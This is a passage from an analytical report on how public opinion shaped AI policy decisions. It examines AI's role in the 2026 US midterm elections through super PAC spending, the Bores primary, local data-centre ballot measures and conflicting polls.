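Public opinion was the same before the breach, when the government was loosening its plans, and after it, when the government was tightening them, so the breach is the obvious explanation for the change. A breach of health records is easy for every citizen to understand, and the delay in reporting it embarrassed the government. Public opinion may have made it politically harder to do nothing once the story was out, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the breach itself.

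If the final rules mainly require foreign companies to report intrusions quickly, they would be a response to the breach. Broader rules on testing, or on AI at work, would suggest that ministers had used the breach as an opportunity to return to the older proposals. As of the November report, these were plans and had placed no new duties on developers.

### How much opinion mattered in each case

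Strong evidence would be, for example, private notes in which a minister wrote that she changed a clause because of a poll, or a decision that shifted soon after public opinion did while nothing else changed. None of these cases has either. "Moderate" below means that public concern explains something the main rival explanation does not, such as the timing. "Weak" means that the decision fits public opinion but would probably have happened anyway.

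Five of the eleven decisions clearly matched majority opinion, four went against it, and two matched it in part. On other issues, policy matches majority opinion about two thirds of the time, so AI does not look like an exception. But the eleven decisions are well-known cases, not a random sample.

| Decision | With the majority? | Best rival explanation | Evidence that opinion mattered | Did developers change what they do? |
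|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit and institutes, 2023 | Yes | Sunak's interest, expert warnings | Weak | Yes, some accept tests before release |
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | No | Industry opposition | None | No |
| SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Expert report, milder bill | Weak | Somewhat, as their own frameworks now bind them |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Partly | Lobbying, California's example | Weak | Not before January 2027 |
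| Senate vote on state laws, July 2025 | Yes | Governors, broadband money, one senator | Moderate | Only indirectly |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | No | Industry allies, rivalry with China | Weak, for the child-safety exception | No |
| No British law on frontier models | No | Growth, American pressure | None | No |
| Delay of the EU's high-risk rules | Probably not | Late standards, business pressure | None | High-risk systems get more time |
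| Leaders' calls for a slowdown, September 2026 | Yes | Break-ins, existing beliefs | Moderate, for the timing | They promised access for evaluators |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Partly | Break-ins, preference for self-regulation | Moderate for the timing, weak for the content | Too early to tell |
| Australia's planned rules, 2026 | Yes | The Medicare breach | Weak | Not yet |

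## AI in the 2026 United States elections

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 came closer to giving ordinary Americans a vote on AI than any decision described so far. AI was a prominent issue in a general election for the first time, and dozens of towns voted on data centres the same day. Candidates close to the AI industry did badly, but so did Republicans in general. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) reports at least 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats for the Democrats, their biggest victory in Congress for half a century. That swing makes it hard to tell how much AI itself mattered.

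### Who paid for the AI campaigns

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The best-funded super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm owns part of OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. The network supports light regulation and a single national standard.

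Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to oppose it. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in this network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections, though such a condition can free other donors' money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

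Two newer groups campaign against candidates they consider too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI workers and from unions of teachers and professors, and says it aims to make AI money "politically toxic". A veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead the other group, Tomorrow Together.

| Group | What it wants | General election record |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light rules, one national standard | Lost three competitive races, won one fairly close race and a number of safe seats |
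| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Defeat of candidates close to the industry | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | The same | All six targets lost |

Both large networks have donors who could profit from the rules those networks favour. Investors in AI companies gain if those companies have fewer legal duties and don't have to follow different rules in each state. Anthropic already does much of what a safety law would require, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a less careful rival. Such a law might also burden smaller competitors. The two camps' positions are closer than their advertisements suggest. Leading the Future says it supports regulation as long as Congress takes the lead, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden state laws. Employees don't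 all side with their bosses, and some OpenAI staff gave to a group allied with Public First.

### Why the published totals differ

News reports' estimates of spending on the election range from $50 million to $250 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives $79 million, and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives $250 million.

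| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs, as recorded by November 6 | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats | Sataua |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of the largest total, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI, in agreement with Sataua. The remaining gap between $72.3 million and $79 million is probably because the trackers count different groups. For the same reason, published figures for spending in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. The highest figure includes a separate super PAC that promotes data centres.

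All of these totals also leave out some spending. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, yet Gage's figure for its whole side of the debate is only $27.9 million. Trackers count only money spent for or against named federal candidates, so they miss salaries and spending on state elections. Some of the original $100 million may also have been pledges rather than money received. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges violates disclosure rules.

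Supporters of light regulation had less money than their opponents, so the election was not a contest between industry money and public opinion. Gage counts $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules or oppose the industry. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent another $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). That is five times what Gage counts for the supporters of light regulation.

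### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight over AI policy was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly and co-author of the RAISE Act. He had worked as a computer engineer, including at the data company Palantir, which he left because of its work on immigration enforcement.

Leading the Future attacked him with advertisements, and Bores warned that this would frighten other legislators away from regulating AI. Public First and its allies then came to his defence. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes how groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million on Bores a week before the vote, while Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged $3.5 million more. Sledge puts the two networks'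 combined spending on this one candidate at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent in primaries that year. (Sataua's figures, $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him, add up to slightly more.)

Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher. AI groups spent almost twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, so his loss was not clearly a victory for industry money. He might have won if both networks had stayed out of the race, or he might have done worse. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so his win was not a rejection of it, and a voter who cared only about that issue could reasonably have chosen either candidate.

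Leading the Future may have cared less about who won the seat than about deterring other legislators from introducing AI bills. Nobody has measured whether it did. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, wasn't deterred, and he won a House seat in November with Public First's support. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

After the primary, Leading the Future became much more cautious. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although it had $34 million in the bank. Sledge calculated that just 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and thinks the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. They may also have preferred safe seats to earn the gratitude of candidates who were certain to win. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics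 was clearly not working.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to the elections website Ballotpedia, and went against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 47 measures, with the same single exception.

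Most of the votes were lopsided. Across Lundry's 47 measures, the side that wanted restrictions won 73% of about 260,000 votes, but the question on the ballot affected the results.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether people want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
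| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules of procedure that don't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

Harwood belongs in the bottom row. About three quarters of its 430 voters rejected a proposal to require an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The proposal's text did not mention data centres. The result should worry anyone who hopes to turn local anger into support for AI safety laws, since most of those laws consist of reviews, reports and hearings. But five small towns are weak evidence, and the average rises to 57% without Harwood.

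These votes also came from places where people already had a reason to object. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected signatures to overturn four decisions that had opened about 546 acres to data centres. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 65% opposed one in their own town. The 260,000 votes are also a tiny number compared with the more than 100 million people who voted in each of the previous two midterms.

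Few of the objections to data centres seem to be about the AI models they run. In late October, the polling company TrueDot asked 1,952 registered voters what worried them about data centres.

| Worry | Share |
|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | 23% |
| Harm from AI | 15% |
| Strain on the electricity grid | 15% |
| Water use | 13% |

OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably prefer that people worry about electricity rather than dangerous models, but the answers fit what others heard. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings, and people in one pollster's focus groups called them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". "Harm from AI" is a broad answer that could include lost jobs, so probably fewer than 15% were thinking about loss of control.

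Local bans on data centres could still affect AI safety indirectly. If enough places refuse them, companies will have less computing power for training, and AI progress may slow. Campaigners for a pause might welcome that, but it would not produce the tests and incident reports that others want.

### Why one poll found 56% and another 1%

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Yet the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose company Cygnal surveyed voters after the election, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the factors that drove people's votes. Other polls showed a similar contrast.

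| What pollsters asked | Answer | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| How much each issue mattered | AI and data centres crucial or major: 56% | NBC exit poll |
| How much each issue mattered | AI data centres crucial: about 25% | AP Voter Poll |
| The most important issue for the country | AI data centres: 3% | NBC, October |
| The most important issue in your vote | Data centres: 3% | TrueDot |
| What drove your vote | AI: 1% | Cygnal |

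Voters in NBC's poll could rate every issue as important. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90% of them, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%. With the 56% for AI and data centres, these figures total 382%, so the average voter called nearly four of the five subjects crucial or major. When people have to name a single issue, the shares can total only 100%, and AI is counted only when someone ranks it above issues such as corruption and prices. Dana, the invented voter who gave AI 10% of the weight in her decision, might well be in NBC's 56% but would not be in Cygnal's 1%.

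TrueDot randomly split its sample to test how much wording alone can inflate such answers. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half first whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only those who said yes were asked how much. In that half, 33% said data centres had influenced them. Both halves took the same survey in the same week, so OpenAI's sponsorship can hardly explain the difference.

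The low figures are also partly misleading, because someone who is angry about her electricity bill and blames a data centre for it may tell a pollster that her main issue is the cost of living. The libertarian magazine Reason makes this point and adds that 3% is far more than AI data centres would have got in 2024. Cygnal's respondents did not vote because of AI, but they named AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

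A small group can still decide a close election. If 1% of all voters switched from one candidate to the other because of AI, the margin would change by two points. Graham lost in South Carolina by 4.4 points, and Jon Husted lost his Senate seat in Ohio by about five. Cygnal's figure is too small to explain either defeat, unless AI mattered much more in those states than it did nationally.

### Whether closeness to the industry cost candidates their seats

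*Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brad Carson called the results an "AI earthquake". Carson co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation and speaks for Public First, so he had an interest in the claim. If he is right, industry-backed candidates should have done worse than similar candidates the industry didn't back. Gage names 13 candidates the two large networks supported in notable races, and their results allow a rough comparison.

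| | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Backed by Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Backed by Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network had backed them. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks supported opposing candidates, and Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat the Republican backed by Public First. Party therefore explains these results much better than AI money does. Thirteen candidates are too few to rule out an additional effect of AI, and some of the money went to primaries months earlier.

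The newer groups' perfect record is also less impressive than it seems. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together both targeted Husted, so their targets' eleven defeats involve only ten people. Nine were Republicans, in a year when their party lost more than 40 House seats to Democrats. If each target already had a hypothetical 80% chance of losing, and the results were independent, all ten would lose about 11% of the time. A national swing links the results, which makes a clean sweep more likely. The swing does not easily explain the defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, a Democratic congressman.

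Groups can also improve their record by choosing easy races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) scrutinises the claim by Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, that 92% of its candidates won. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. White is also right that most of the two industries' money in competitive races backed losing candidates, but most of it came from the cryptocurrency industry, including $64 million spent in Ohio to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

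Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The day after the election, it reported that boosters were most likely to be among the defeated. By its count, 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost (87%) were boosters. It also wrote that two of the five defeated Republican senators were boosters, but gave this as "60 percent" instead of 40%. One of the two, Ashley Hinson, was actually a House member running for an open Senate seat. The House count was early, and many more House Republicans turned out to have lost.

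Even with correct figures, the scorecard would need a comparison with the incumbents who survived. In a hypothetical House where 170 of 200 Republicans were boosters and a fifth of both boosters and non-boosters lost, 34 of the 40 defeated Republicans would be boosters, even though both groups lost at the same rate.

| | Lost | Kept their seats | Share who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosters | 34 | 136 | 20% |
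| Others | 6 | 24 | 20% |

Boosters would then make up 34 of the 40 losers, or 85%, even though being a booster had made no difference. A fair test would compare boosters with other Republicans in equally competitive districts. It would also have to account for the partisan divide in support for data centres, since Republicans averaged 3.64 on that part of the scorecard and Democrats 1.97.

Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). *Reason* reports that Democrats who featured data centres prominently tended to do worse than those who didn't. This is some evidence against the view that AI upended the elections. However, *Reason* suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue did less to distinguish the candidates.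 Campaigns may also have used these advertisements most in difficult districts, where a Democrat would have done worse anyway.

Other evidence suggests that AI did help Democrats a little. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a poll that gave them a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas, though a climate campaign group commissioned it. A Republican committee's memo in August reportedly called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". In South Carolina the Democrat Annie Andrews attacked Graham over her support from the industry, calling her "Data Center Darline". The industry's money may have hurt Graham more than it helped her, although Andrews also benefited from the national swing towards Democrats.

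In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In some places, the issue of AI probably strengthened a Democratic campaign about prices and corruption, but the evidence doesn't show that it decided who controls Congress.

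### What the winners have promised

The most specific promises came from new governors. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Greg Abbott in Texas, campaigned for a halt to data centre construction until the state legislates on water, electricity, air and property rights. Texas accounts for 41% of the new American data centre capacity expected in 2028, so a long halt could affect the whole industry. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes similarly tough positions among the Democrats elected governor in Ohio and Georgia, but Curi notes that it isn't clear what their policies will be.

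Plans in Congress are vaguer. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a likely presidential candidate, used his victory speech to attack technology leaders who "dig bunkers for themselves" while warning that their own products could cause extinction. The speech was strong rhetoric about existential risk rather than legislation, and Curi's account of the results includes no AI agenda from the leaders of either party in Congress. Wiener, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Matt Little of Minnesota will increase the number of members who care about AI safety, but new members seldom control what comes to a vote.

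Some Republicans also want to act. Spicer (2026), President Trump's first press secretary, argues in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that the party lost ground on AI safety and should write the White House Accord into law. His proposal could give Democrats something to negotiate over, and they will need Republican help. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, where Democrats hold 54 seats. Trump can also veto any bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes.
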